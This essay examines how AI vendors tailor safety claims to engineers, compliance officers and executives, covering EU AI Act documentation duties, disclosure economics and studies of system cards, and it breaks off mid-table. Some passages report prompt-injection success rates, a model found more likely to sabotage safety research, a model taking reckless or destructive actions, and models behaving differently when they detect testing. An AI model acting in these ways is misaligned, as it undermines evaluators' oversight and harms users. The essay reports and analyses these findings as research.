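# How vendor safety claims about AI products are tailored to different buyers

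## Who buys AI products, and what each buyer is given to read

AI vendors describe the safety of their products in several kinds of document because the people involved in a purchase do different jobs. Engineers read technical reports, compliance officers collect questionnaires, certificates and auditors' reports, and executives mostly see launch posts and sales pages. All of these can describe the same safeguard, which here means a measure to stop an AI product from causing harm, such as a filter, a refusal or a rule about who gets access. A safeguard's limits are the stated conditions under which it fails, works less well or lacks testing. Tailoring is when a vendor describes one safeguard differently to different readers by selecting facts, changing the wording or varying the detail. This is ordinary in any trade. The worry with AI products is that the limits tend to appear in the documents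 for engineers, who seldom sign the contract.

### One purchase, from pitch to signature

In this invented example, an insurance broker with 400 employees wants an assistant to read customers' emails and attachments and draft replies. The vendor is a small software company whose product runs on a large model rented from a big AI developer, so two companies back the safety claims. Real buyers go through the steps below in varying order and skip some.

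The chief operating officer hears the pitch and has to judge whether the product would save enough work to justify a trial, and whether it could embarrass the firm. She reads the vendor's sales page and perhaps the developer's launch post, which announces a new model. Marketing staff usually write both, and safety gets little room near the top. The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has one sentence on how the generally available model's safeguards work, which calls them "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse". A section on safety comes later. One sentence may well be enough for someone deciding whether to run a trial.

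Two engineers then connect the assistant to a test mailbox to judge whether it works and what happens when it goes wrong. The obvious danger is prompt injection, which is text hidden in material an AI reads to make it act against its user's wishes. An assistant that opens strangers' attachments all day will encounter some. The engineers' main source is the system card, a technical report that a developer publishes with a model. The developer's research and safety staff write it, and it covers the model's abilities, safety tests and known faults. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outlines the card for Anthropic's November 2026 models, which has a part on prompt injection. The engineers may also find a model card, a shorter standard description of one model with its intended use, test results and limitations. The users of model cards are often developers themselves (Puhlfürß, 2025,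 *Model Cards Revisited*).

Companies use different names for these documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards for their frontier models, and Meta as the publisher of 22 cards, written for general users, about the systems behind Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which serve much the same purpose, and Google relies on model cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the section on limitations and known biases perhaps the most useful part of a system card for buyers, because a buyer who knows about a weakness can add its own controls. If the broker's engineers learn that the injection filter is weak on attachments, they can switch attachments off or require a person to approve each reply.

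The next buyer is the compliance officer, who has to judge whether the firm could later defend the purchase to a regulator or an angry customer, and whether the vendor will look after customers' data. He sends the vendor a procurement questionnaire, which is a fixed list of questions. The vendor's security staff fill it in and its lawyers check the wording. He also asks for an attestation report, usually a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor states that the company's controls meet set criteria. The vendor keeps such papers on a trust portal, a website for security and compliance documents, and shows some of them only to people who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Government buyers in the United States rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's general practices, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). In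 the broker's case, the people who tested the model wrote none of the documents the compliance officer reads.

Lawyers on both sides negotiate the contract, and the vendor's lawyers attach an acceptable use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the product. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model cards, which inform, from acceptable use policies, which set norms, and licences, which create legal duties. So whether an engineer knew about a limit does not determine who pays when the safeguard fails.

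The file then goes back to the chief operating officer for signature. She has to weigh the savings against whatever her colleagues found, probably by reading a two-page memo from her own staff with the vendor's slides attached. This means the buyer's employees can tailor safety claims too. If the engineers noted "weak on attachments" but the memo reads "IT has tested security", the broker's own staff have left out the limitation, and comparing vendor documents would not reveal the omission.

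Large vendors divide this work among research, security, legal and marketing staff. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people on the vendor side about the FactSheet, a disclosure form for public-sector buyers. They included two chief executives, a chief technology officer, a marketing lead and the sole member of a one-person firm. At a company that small, the same person may write both the pitch and the technical answers, so a difference between the two can hardly arise because one department doesn't know what another is doing.

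### Useful tailoring and the other kind

A system card is too long and detailed to be useful to every customer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they appear, skipped parts of one whose length he gave as 319 pages in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A chief operating officer will read less. Buyers also ask for less detail. A finance specialist in a city government told Kuehnert and colleagues, "We don't want to get technical about how [the AI] works." Researchers have responded by turning static documentation into visual, adjustable formats for people without technical training. *PASTA* (2026) describes examples of this work, including Interactive Model Cards and Impact Assessment Cards.

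An executive who reads only a short summary can still learn unfavorable facts about a product's safety. In the opening summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Tailoring can take four forms: shortening, translating, selecting and contradicting. Suppose the system card for the broker's assistant includes this sentence: "The attack success rate for prompt injections was 2% in the text of an email and 20% in attachments." The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that get past a safeguard. The examples below apply each form to that sentence.

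- Shortening: "The filter stops most prompt injections but is weaker on attachments."
- Translating: "If a stranger hides instructions in an attachment, the assistant will follow them about one time in five, against one in fifty for the email itself."
- Selecting: "The filter stops 98% of prompt injections in the text of an email."
- Contradicting: "The filter protects your staff from prompt injection wherever it hides."

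The shortened version omits the numbers but keeps the limit. The translated version keeps both and is arguably better for an executive than the original, though it introduces a small error, because the 20% describes the attacks in the test and real attackers may do better or worse. The contradicting version is false. The selected version is true, but it is the most likely to get the broker into trouble, because the broker's customers send attachments all day.

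Shortening is hard to distinguish from selecting, because every summary leaves something out. A workable test is whether the missing fact would change what this particular reader decides. The selected sentence omits nothing that matters to a company whose assistant never opens attachments, but it omits the one fact the broker needed. Nobody can classify a vendor's statement without knowing who read it and for what purpose, so selection is difficult to study and to prove against anyone.

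Documents can also become inconsistent unintentionally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9 and lists corrections from June 11. Most are trivial, such as wrong model names on figures, but according to one, the earlier text had described the initial version of a set of safeguards. Any sales page or questionnaire answer copied from the card before the corrections could have been out of date by June 11.

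### What EU law tells developers to tell whom

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, to produce separate accounts for different readers. Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out three. The first is a technical file, including the model's evaluation results, for regulators who request it. The second is for "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The third is a public summary of the content used for training.

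Two annexes set the minimum contents, and they differ most on safety. Annex XI, the list for regulators, covers design choices, training data, computing power and energy use. For models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, it adds evaluation results, the method for identifying limitations and a description of adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model on purpose. Annex XII, the list for downstream companies, covers what the model is for, how to connect it and where its data came from, but not test results or adversarial testing. Article 53 does say that downstream companies must get enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but Annex XII includes no specific item on limitations.

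The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) was drafted by independent experts, and signing it is voluntary. It includes a *Model Documentation Form*, where crosses on every row show who should receive the information: the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, or downstream companies.

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
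|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's size) | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing power for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

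Some of these differences reflect relevance, since a regulator has no use for a list of required software. Others reflect confidentiality, since regulators have a legal duty to protect the trade secrets they receive. Regulators get the information listed for them only on request, and only the items strictly necessary to their task, whereas developers must give downstream companies the information listed for them without being asked. If a downstream company requests more information about a model's limitations, a signatory must normally answer within 14 days if the information is necessary for integrating the model or complying with the Act, though this only helps companies that know what to ask.

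The form's row for intended uses covers the uses that the developer has specified in its instructions, terms and conditions, sales materials and technical documentation. The row is written as if these sources agree, and the form has no box for cases where they don't.

Tailoring by law uses a public form, so a downstream company can see that the form has a row on bias detection and that its own column in that row is empty. A sales page has no such grid, so when it doesn't mention a limit, the reader can't tell whether the sales department left it out or the product doesn't have it.

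The broker is in none of the columns. It uses a finished product and doesn't build on the model, so the information that Article 53 requires for downstream companies goes to its vendor. The broker gets the public training summary and whatever else the vendor chooses or has agreed to pass on.

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the European Commission had begun enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, and that downstream companies had a dedicated channel for reporting developers who break them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests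 for information*. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show in another way that it meets the documentation duties. An amending law postponed separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

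### Five questions for the evidence

Whether tailoring hides the limits of safeguards is really five questions, and a study that answers one of them often leaves the others open.

1. Does the statement about a safeguard differ by reader? Someone has to lay the documents for one product side by side.
2. Does a limit drop out? Two accounts can differ in length and vocabulary and still both contain the warning about attachments.
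3. Why does it drop out? The writer may have lacked space, feared a lawsuit or a competitor, or wanted the sale. Or the writer never knew: vendors who build on another company's model told Kuehnert and colleagues that they often could not disclose what they had no access to.
4. Does the reader end up with a false belief? An executive whose engineers have warned her about attachments may read a one-sided sales page and come to no harm. Only studies of readers can settle this.
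5. Does the product fall short of the claim? A vendor can tell engineers, compliance officers and executives exactly the same thing and be wrong each time, and only a test of the product would show it.

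## What economic theory predicts when one seller addresses several readers

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when a seller will be honest with readers who want different things. Their models are mostly useful for explaining why a seller leaves a limitation out of its description of a product, which depends on whether the reader can check the claim. Nobody can check "strong safeguards", because the phrase has no fixed meaning, but an engineer with the same test could catch a lie in "the filter let through 20% of test attacks in attachments".

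### Claims that readers can't check

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and can't be verified. In the model, a sender knows which of two states the world is in, but two receivers don't. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the true state. The sender cares which action each receiver chooses.

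Let v be what the sender gains when one receiver acts on the truth instead of a falsehood, and w the same for the other receiver. Either can be negative, and both can differ between the two states. The sender can be credible to the first receiver in private if v is at least zero in both states, and to the second if w is. It can be credible to both in public if v + w is at least zero in both states. So a sender that can be credible to each receiver in private can also be credible to both in public. The reverse doesn't hold, because a large gain from one receiver can outweigh a small loss from the other. This leaves five possible combinations of private and public credibility.

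| Case | Honest to reader A in private | Honest to reader B in private | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | No | No | Yes |
| Subversion | Yes | No | No |
| No communication | No | No | No |

Mutual discipline requires that a seller be tempted to mislead its audiences in opposite directions. A firm wants its bond rater to think profits are high and its union to think they are low, so a public lie that helps with one hurts with the other. An AI vendor that also sold a monitoring service might be in this position, because it would want executives to think its filter is strong and engineers to think the filter needs monitoring.

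One-sided discipline and subversion matter more for ordinary AI sales. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A vendor knows that its safeguard is weak. If the engineer believes it is strong, the vendor loses 4 through a failed deployment. If the executive believes it is strong, the vendor gains 2 from the deal. Saying "weak" yields 0 with either of them. (If the safeguard were strong, the vendor would want both to know.)

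- In private, the vendor tells the engineer the truth, since 0 beats −4, and misleads the executive, since 2 beats 0.
- In public, the lie would yield 2 − 4 = −2, so the vendor tells both the truth. This is one-sided discipline: the engineer's presence keeps the vendor honest with the executive.
- Now raise the executive's deal to 6. The public lie yields 6 − 4 = 2, so the public statement becomes false. This is subversion, and the engineer is better served by a private conversation.

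Whether tailoring makes vendors more or less candid therefore depends on how much the deal is worth. A rule requiring vendors to describe a safeguard the same way to everyone would help the executive when the deal is worth 2. When it is worth 6, the rule would keep the engineer from learning the truth and wouldn't help the executive.

Saying that a vendor misleads an executive assumes that she believes its claims. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, readers know the sender's incentives. An executive who realises that the vendor would call any safeguard strong ignores the claim and keeps her earlier view. She is still uninformed, but the pitch doesn't give her a false belief.

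A vendor may also do best by saying nothing to anyone. Farrell and Gibbons's example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay with the firm as long as neither knows who will get it. The same can happen in the illustration if the deal is again worth 2 and, without information, the engineer adds his own controls and the executive signs anyway. A vendor with a weak safeguard then gets the deal with no risk of a failed deployment, whereas telling the truth publicly would get it 0. A vendor with a strong safeguard loses a little from silence, say 1, because the engineer adds controls he doesn't need. If the vendor must choose a policy before it knows its test results, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of a weak safeguard is above one in three.

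Some laboratory evidence supports the basic idea. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play a game of this kind and found that adding a second audience changed the communication between the sender and the receiver. More information also got through in games where the theory allows an honest outcome.

In the model, each reader makes a separate choice, which is a weakness here because the insurance broker's engineers, compliance officer and chief operating officer all contribute to a single purchase. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) examines a project that goes ahead if a principal proposes it and at least k of n people approve. A principal that wants the project wants every approval it can get, so in private it sends each person the message most likely to win that person's approval. The approvers know this, so they learn nothing from the messages beyond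 the fact of the proposal. Private tailoring gains the principal nothing, and a public message can achieve any outcome that private ones can.

Taken literally, the model implies that a vendor has no strategic reason to tailor its claims to the broker's staff. But vendors do write different documents for different readers, so either those readers are less wary than those in the model or the documents differ for nonstrategic reasons, such as saving the reader's time.

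Private messages can benefit a seller that needs to persuade only some of its audience. In *Persuading part of an audience* (2019), the sender always gives its targets the most favorable message and uses what it tells everyone else to make that message believable. The readers in that model start out alike, so it fits a vendor pitching to a hundred similar firms better than one pitching to the broker, where everybody knows who signs. Vendors can also combine public and private messages, such as a public system card and private questionnaire answers. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) shows that the sender can gain from using both.

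### Claims that readers can check

If a seller can prove its claims, a sufficiently suspicious buyer can work out the whole truth even if no law requires the seller to disclose it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained this with a box of apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

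Economists call the process unravelling. To see it step by step, suppose that four vendors have filters that block 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of test attacks. Buyers know this range but not which vendor has which filter, and they pay more for a filter they expect to be better. (The numbers are again invented.)

1. If nobody publishes a result, buyers expect the average, 75%. The vendor at 90% gains by publishing.
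2. The three silent vendors now average 70%, so the vendor at 80% publishes.
3. The remaining two average 65%, so the vendor at 70% publishes.
4. Only the vendor at 60% is left. Buyers know what its silence means, and it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

Grossman showed that this works with a single seller and a buyer who has no experience of that seller. The buyer only has to consider what a better seller would have said. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data. Because the salesman can always show everything, he never chooses a report that makes the buyer expect less than the full truth would. The buyer's expectations are therefore never too low, and since they are right on average, they can't be too high either and must match the truth every time.

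Milgrom then assumed that the buyer can take in only k of N facts, which fits AI documents closely. In one possible outcome, the salesman reports the k most favorable facts, and the buyer correctly infers that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Say a vendor has tested its filter on four kinds of attack and blocked 98%, 95%, 90% and 80%. A sales page with room for two figures shows 98% and 95%. A wary executive correctly concludes that the others are 95% or lower, but she can't tell whether the worst is 94% or 10%. An engineer who reads all four figures learns that it is 80%. So the short version can omit a limitation because the reader can take in only so much, even when every claim is true and nobody is fooled.

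In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler found that when the sender can prove its claims, mutual discipline disappears and mutual subversion becomes possible, in which the sender reveals everything to each reader in private but not in public. The sender is better off communicating publicly in that case. A buyer facing such a vendor would do well to ask its questions privately.

Some facts about quality are too expensive to prove. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and an AI vendor's claim of "strong safeguards" is similar. Grossman proposed warranties for such cases. A buyer who can't judge how well a car is built can still see whether it breaks down, and a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns gives the buyer a reason to suspect the car. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't offer warranties more often, and remarked that he couldn't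 buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm. An AI vendor's equivalent would be a promise to pay if its safety filter fails.

### Why AI vendors can keep quiet

Unravelling requires a reader who notices that something is missing. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An executive who has never heard of prompt injection won't notice that a sales page has no figure for attachments. *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) showed that if too few customers would understand a disclosure, the seller may not make it, and that requiring it by law then helps at least some customers. To Grossman himself, disclosure laws seemed useful where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Laboratory experiments can test whether real readers distrust silence.

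Readers can be suspicious of missing information only if they know it is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out options for publishing what outside evaluators find at an AI developer. Under one option, the evaluators publish only the developer's name, the purpose of the review and its dates, so readers know that findings exist but not what they are. Under another, the developer can ask for sensitive passages to be removed from the report, and the evaluators indicate whether the removals affect their conclusions. Buyers would then know when to start asking questions, and the unravelling argument depends mostly on their knowing this.

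Disclosure must also be nearly free, and Grossman warned that his theorem fails when it isn't. Publishing exactly which attacks get past a filter may help attackers, and it may help competitors too. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled an AI laboratory with proof that its own system has a dangerous capability. A warning lets others prepare defences, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. The laboratory warns with probability (b − Kx)/C, where b is its benefit from warning, K its loss if the rival speeds up, x the chance of that, and C the highest possible cost of preparing the report. K is larger for an advanced laboratory, which has more of a lead to lose. With b = 3, x = ½ and C = 10, a laboratory with K = 1 warns 25% of the time and one with K = 4 only 10% of the time. (These numbers are an illustration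 too.)

In the apple example, the seller with the most to show speaks first, but in Ding's model the advanced laboratory stays silent more often, so a buyer who reads silence as a sign of a backward laboratory would be wrong. Ding's model is about dangerous capabilities, though, and a rival probably learns much less about a laboratory's research progress from the flaws in its filter. The argument is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving a filter's limits off a sales page.

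The apple seller also knows how many apples are in the box, whereas a vendor may not know how its filter handles attachments and can choose not to find out. If buyers can't tell whether the vendor ran a test, a silent vendor could always just have no figure to report. Milgrom saw this problem and left it for later work.

### Selective disclosure about the environment

In *Greenwash*, Lyon and Maxwell (2011) built a model around this uncertainty. They define greenwash as truthfully disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance while withholding the bad, to create an overly positive image. In one of their cases, a US government program let electric utilities report emissions project by project. The participating utilities reported reductions between 1995 and 2003 while their actual emissions rose.

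In the model, a firm has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and it may or may not learn the results. It can withhold what it learns but can't lie about it. If it reports a success while hiding a failure, an activist may catch it and penalize it. The interesting case is when the firm knows of one success and one failure.

The same model applies to the broker's vendor. Suppose the filter passed a test on email text and failed one on attachments. Each pass adds 1 to what buyers will pay, and a fail adds 0. Buyers think that each test had a 50% chance of a pass and that the vendor had a 50% chance of knowing each result. If the vendor publishes both results, buyers pay 1. If it publishes only the pass, buyers can't tell whether it lacks a second result or is hiding a failure. The filter would be worth 1.5 on average in the first case and 1 in the second. The first case is twice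 as likely, so buyers pay ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 1, or about 1.33. The vendor gains about 0.33 by hiding the failure, and an honest vendor with only the one pass loses about 0.17 because others hide their failures.

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught times the size of the punishment. In this example, a vendor always hides the failure if the expected penalty is below ⅓ and publishes both results if it is above ½. Between those values, the vendor hides the failure some of the time.

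More pressure doesn't always produce more information. Lyon and Maxwell found that once the expected penalty exceeds the difference in value between a success and a failure, no firm greenwashes, but some stop reporting. Let r be the chance that an activity turns out well and θ the chance that the firm knows the result. A firm with one success and one failure discloses both if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and says nothing if r is above it. At θ = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.67, so a firm with a good reputation (r = 0.8) says nothing. At θ = 0.9 the threshold rises to 0.91, and the same firm discloses both. A firm that people already expect to do well loses much more by admitting a failure than it gains by announcing a success, so it has reason to stay silent. But the more likely the firm is to know its results, the less people will attribute its silence to ignorance.

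In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a firm gains nothing from installing a system that tracks its environmental impact, because having one makes it harder to plead ignorance. They acknowledge that they leave out the other benefits of such systems. For an AI vendor, one obvious benefit of measuring is finding weaknesses so that it can fix them.

The analogy with AI holds when a vendor makes true statements about a safeguard with several parts and outsiders don't know which parts the vendor tested. It is weaker on detection, because the firm in Lyon and Maxwell's model makes one public disclosure, which an activist can read, while a sales pitch or questionnaire answer may never leave the buyer's office. That lowers the chance of getting caught and makes selective disclosure more attractive. But if the AI developer has published the missing limit in its system card, anyone who reads both documents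 can catch the omission. The buyer of an AI product also has a better reason to look, because it bears much of the harm from a weak safeguard, whereas pollution mostly harms people other than the buyer.

### Predictions that data could refute

Farrell and Gibbons's model implies that when a vendor always wants to impress executives, and they can't check its claims, its private pitch to them carries no information. Vendors with weak filters should therefore use much the same words as vendors with strong ones. A researcher could compare pitches with outside test results, and if vendors with weaker filters made more modest claims, the model would be wrong about private pitches. Statements that both engineers and executives read should become more candid as failed deployments get more expensive, and less candid as deals get bigger. If candour were unrelated to either, that would also count against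 the model.

Grossman's and Milgrom's models imply that vendors stay silent only about their worst results. If outsiders ran the missing tests and often got good results, silence would not be the bad sign these models imply. Milgrom's version with limited attention also implies that a short document contains the best results from the long one. One counterexample is an Anthropic system card that puts a raised risk rating in its opening summary. However, Grossman assumed a seller who will never deal with the buyer again, which a large AI developer can't count on.

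Lyon and Maxwell's model implies that scrutiny reduces selective disclosure, and there is some evidence on this from outside AI. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), on the site Work in Progress, summarises a global study that measured whether companies disclosed many minor environmental indicators while leaving out the important ones. Scrutiny from civil society and others appeared to be a key factor in how often companies did this. But Lyon had expected greenwashing to decline and was surprised by an explosion of it, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. That doesn't refute the model, since penalties may have stayed too low.

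A harder test of Lyon and Maxwell's model would be its prediction that, as scrutiny increases, vendors with good reputations and patchy testing publish less, while those with poor reputations and thorough testing publish more. A researcher could test this for AI by checking whether vendors report the tests that matter most to a given buyer or only the easy ones. If scrutiny made well-regarded vendors with patchy testing publish more of their failures, the model would be wrong about AI.

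## What studies of system cards and model cards find

One would expect vendors to be most candid with engineers, who can check their claims. Several research teams have studied how much evidence the documents for engineers contain. Most split the documents into separate claims or topics and graded each one, while others read a single system card closely.

### How many claims can a reader check?

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a model-testing project at Stanford University. The three-point grading scale followed the policy of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles for AI. Overall, 38.1% of the claims got the top grade, "well-supported", and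 20.1% got the lowest, "unsubstantiated". Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The grades measure whether a reader can verify a claim, so a true claim can still be graded unsubstantiated. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* tests more narrowly whether someone could validate a claim using only the information released alongside it. Chaudhury graded 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers on six criteria. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

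Claims about the insurance broker's email filter can illustrate the main reasons for failure. "The filter stops most prompt injections" is too ambiguous to check, because "most" could mean 51% or 99%. "The filter stopped 98% of test attacks" is clearer, but it leaves out which attacks the vendor used and how often it tried each one. If the vendor describes the test in full but keeps the attacks private, the engineer still can't repeat it. Vendors may withhold the attacks to avoid helping attackers, which could partly explain why safety claims scored lowest.

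Mahule's 38.1% has an interval of 33.5% to 42.8%, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data (bootstrapping). The interval is about as wide as one would expect if all 412 claims were independent. But each document supplied four or five claims on average, and a team that supports one claim badly will probably support others badly too, so the real uncertainty is likely larger. The overall figure also isn't purely about vendors, because it includes the HELM reports, which Stanford researchers write. And another grader might draw the line between "well-supported" and the middle grade elsewhere.

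Chae and colleagues ran a much larger study, which required a cruder method. They searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for safety keywords from a US government risk framework. They found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of the models, but the developers often wrote only a general disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how they had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards got worse. Such a disclaimer is true of practically every language model, so it gives an engineer nothing to act on. The keyword search can't distinguish a card with a page of bias results from one that merely mentions bias.

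Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the number of safety keywords in its card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. This fits poorly with the economic theory that readers punish silence, because developers whose cards omit safety information should then have lost users. However, anyone can download these models, and many users probably never read the card. Keyword counts depended more on the developer. Meta and Google used many safety keywords, while the cards for the Chinese Qwen models had few.

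Puhlfürß and two co-authors compared each of ten cards with 43 requirements drawn mainly from published guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, but only one explained measures to make it safer, and none explained how the developer protected it from outside attack. These cards therefore described risks more often than safeguards, whereas a typical sales page does the reverse. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten, so average cards may well be worse. One author did most of the coding in each round.

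### The Simula analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

The frontier developers write far longer documents, and critics usually complain that the bad news in them is hard to find. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the Norwegian research institute Simula, makes this complaint in detail. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to a few vetted partners. A team led by Michael Riegler compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but didn't test the models.

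Simula's team mainly argued that safety got worse in three areas and that Anthropic reported this "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The team considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate the model. Mythos 5 was also worse at blocking prompt injections and handling conversations about self-harm.

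This charge is wrong about self-harm, as anyone can check in the card's opening summary, which takes up two of its roughly 300 pages. There, Anthropic admits "some regressions" in how the model responds to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It says it largely dealt with both by changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in its own claude.ai app. That change doesn't carry over to companies that build their own assistants on the model, because they write their own system prompts. The broker's vendor would have had to notice the sentence in the summary and fix the problem itself.

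The charge is partly right about prompt injection. The summary calls Mythos 5's resistance to attacks "broadly comparable" to that of its two predecessors and mentions that the model had the best result yet on an outside benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. The card also covers other tests, in which attackers adapt their methods to the model. Mythos 5 could have done better on one kind of test and worse on another, so both accounts may be accurate. But the only injection test the summary names is the one with the record result. Milgrom's model predicts this kind of selection when a seller has room for only a few facts.

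The charge is strongest on the AISI result, which the summary leaves out. The card's section on AISI's alignment tests starts on page 129. In the summary, Anthropic calls the model's behavior "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind that of Claude Mythos Preview, so someone who reads only the summary would learn of a small step back but not the sevenfold one. How bad the omission is depends on the underlying rates, and Simula's online summary gives only the ratio. A sevenfold increase could be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

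How much a test result matters also depends on the reader. The AISI result would hardly affect an insurance broker's decision, because the broker's AI assistant does no safety research. A government that relies on AI models to help test other AI models would want the result on the first page.

"Reassuring headline" therefore fairly describes how the summary handles one result, but it describes the whole summary less fairly. The summary also includes two statements that a company seeking only to reassure readers would have left out: that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that Anthropic's judgment about the risk of novel biological and chemical weapons is much less clear than for earlier models. Simula also criticises a safeguard that lowered performance without users being told, which Anthropic had already changed in its corrections of June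 11.

Simula presents all this as an industry-wide problem. It found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. For Google, it describes similarities in transparency and reporting but doesn't mention specific safety results that got worse. It credits Anthropic with giving more information than either rival on how its models compare with competitors' and on contamination (when a model has seen test questions during training), but reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing some details about contamination. A pattern across three companies is suggestive, though the same team chose the cards and decided what counted as a headline.

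### Limits that engineers can't use

Some cards disclose a limit on the tests but give readers little idea of how much it matters. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) made this complaint about Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavior tests, signals inside the model showed this awareness shaping a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. This seriously limits the tests, because a model might behave better when it thinks it is being watched. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, so engineers who read the card can't tell how much less to trust the tests.

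Different definitions also make it hard for buyers to compare vendors. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about chain-of-thought monitoring, a safeguard that checks the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The audit grades each of five indicators as fully disclosed, partly disclosed or not reported. All three companies had published results, and OpenAI had even reported a notable decline in how well this monitoring works on GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defines and measures the relevant concepts in its own way, so a buyer can't directly compare its scores with OpenAI's.

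### Scoring whole companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the largest regular effort to score how much AI companies disclose about their general-purpose (or "foundation") models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover how a company built its flagship model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

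Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information with help from an AI agent. Two researchers then independently scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Random answers with the same share of yeses would agree a little over half the time. The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and gave the companies a chance to respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

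The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The scores for safeguards get lower as the questions get more demanding:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
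|---|---|
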